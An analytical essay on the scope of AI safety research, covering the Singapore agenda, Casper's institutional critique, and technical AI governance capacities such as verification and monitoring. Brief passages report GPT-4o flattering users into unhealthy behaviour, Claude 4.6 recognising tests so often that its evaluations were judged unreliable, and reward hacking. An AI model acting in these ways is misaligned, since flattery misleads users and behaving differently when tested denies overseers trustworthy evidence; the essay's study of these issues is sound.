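The Singapore agenda itself provides some of the best evidence that technical research is not enough. It states that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and that child safety depends mainly on companies adopting common safeguards. Casper and Mindermann cite an estimate that realistic AI videos appearing to show child sexual abuse increased by more than 26,000% between 2024 and 2025. They attribute the growth in sexual abuse material and "nudification" partly to open models and partly to commercial services without effective safeguards.

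A better filter would do little good at a company that has not installed the existing ones. Finding out whether fines, legal liability or an industry standard would persuade the company to install them is policy research. But making durable safeguards for open models is still partly a technical problem, because anyone who downloads a model can try to remove them.

The statement about preventable incidents is an expert judgement, not based on a count of incidents. Some failures clearly did require better methods. In April 2025, OpenAI's tests reportedly missed that GPT-4o had come to agree with users so readily that it endorsed some people's unhealthy behaviour. Models that recognise when they are being tested are another unsolved technical problem. Apollo Research, an evaluation group, found so much of this recognition in Claude 4.6 that it concluded its tests could not provide reliable evidence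 of the model's alignment.

Casper, who helped lead the writing of the Singapore agenda the following year, argued in *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* (March 2025) that the safety community was too focused on technical alignment, meaning getting AI systems to serve their operators' intentions. He compared AI with nuclear technology, which reliably does what its users want, though nuclear war remains a danger because of institutions. He thought the community should prioritize government capacity, transparency and accountability, and preparation for disasters. *Pluralism in AI Governance* (2026) similarly argues that safety depends on institutional design and democratic accountability as well as on code.

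One commenter replied to Casper with a comparison to biological laboratories. Inventing the strictest containment methods was not a waste of time, the commenter argued, even though some laboratories study dangerous viruses without adequate precautions. One group can make those methods cheaper and easier to use while another campaigns for their adoption. Casper answered that he was not against technical solutions, but objected that frontier companies and their allies gave alignment more attention than its usefulness justified.

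This division of labour is a reasonable defence of the Singapore agenda, as long as someone is funding the other half. The agenda could help by stating, as it does for child safety, what currently stops companies from using each method it recommends.

### Technical AI governance

Some research uses technical methods to solve policy problems. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) defines technical AI governance as technical analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI. The paper distinguishes this field from safety research because the field does not aim directly at making AI systems safer. It places technical AI governance within AI governance, alongside non-technical work in law, economics and politics.

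For example, engineers might find a way for a developer to prove how much compute it used to train a model without revealing its code or data. The problem is purely technical, but hardly anyone would need the solution if no law set a compute threshold.

Reuel and colleagues sort the field by six capacities needed to govern AI. The examples in the last column are illustrations and do not come from their paper.

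| Capacity | What it involves | Example from GPAI rules |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Evaluating AI systems and their effects on society | Testing whether a model near the EU threshold is really general |
| Access | Letting outsiders study models and data without unacceptable costs to privacy | Giving independent testers access to an unreleased model |
| Verification | Checking what developers claim | Confirming a reported figure for training compute |
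| Security | Protecting models, data and chips from theft and tampering | Preventing the theft of a frontier model's weights |
| Operationalisation | Turning legal aims into technical requirements | Specifying what counts as performing a task "competently" |
| Ecosystem monitoring | Following how AI develops and spreads | Estimating how many models exceed 10²⁵ FLOP |

The Singapore agenda includes a lot of this work even though it excludes policy research. One of its goals is a secure way for outsiders to test models without directly seeing the parameters, and without the developer seeing which tests they run. Several people, including Casper, Bucknall and Bengio, contributed to both documents.

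Reuel and colleagues avoid judging whether particular rules are desirable, but the available tools can influence which rules governments choose. The EU relies on training compute partly because its AI Office considered benchmarks too immature, so the state of technical research has already affected the law. If chips became easy to monitor while psychological harm remained hard to measure, governments would probably write more rules about chips.

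The tools can also be misused. Reuel and colleagues give the example of chip monitoring, which a government could use to supervise the largest training runs or to spy on people who use the same hardware for legitimate purposes. They warn against relying only on technical fixes for social problems, and add that some problems may need mainly non-technical solutions, such as giving countries affected by AI a say in international decisions about it.

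### Do scope statements affect research?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini write that a field's boundaries influence who works with whom, how researchers judge each other's work and which experts take part in public debate. Fearnley and Habli add that boundaries help determine how funders allocate money. These effects are plausible, but neither paper measures whether a scope statement has changed what anyone funded or published.

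A historical example suggests that research agendas can matter. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces much of today's work on alignment, control and interpretability to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that set out five technical problems, including reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Researchers might have worked on these problems anyway as AI improved, so the 2016 paper's influence is hard to isolate.

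Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, provide more recent evidence about divisions within the field. They surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17, asking what they thought of research with human participants. Technical researchers tended to value such research less than others did, and they collaborated across disciplines less often. The most important barriers were a lack of time, money and access to participants, though many also reported tensions with their mentors or institutions.

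The study does not test the effect of scope statements, and the differences may come from how people trained. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through one conference, and more than 90% of respondents were in North America or Europe. Their findings are still relevant to risk thresholds, because measuring how much a model helps novices requires novices as participants. A team of technical researchers working alone may prefer to give the model a written exam, which is cheaper and more familiar.

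Bo and colleagues point to explainable AI as an earlier field where this kind of preference caused trouble. Researchers developed ways to show how a model had reached its answer, assuming this would help people work with it. Later experiments found that explanations could make people rely on a model too much and reach worse decisions.

Researchers could test whether scope matters by studying the *International AI Safety Report*, whose 2026 edition dropped several topics that the 2025 edition had covered. They could count new grants and papers on bias, privacy and copyright before and after the change, and compare funders that use the report with funders that don't. The result would not be conclusive, because other things changed in the same period, including the arrival of the UN panel. But if funders that use the report cut their spending on these topics much more than the others did, that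 would be the first real measurement supporting the critics.
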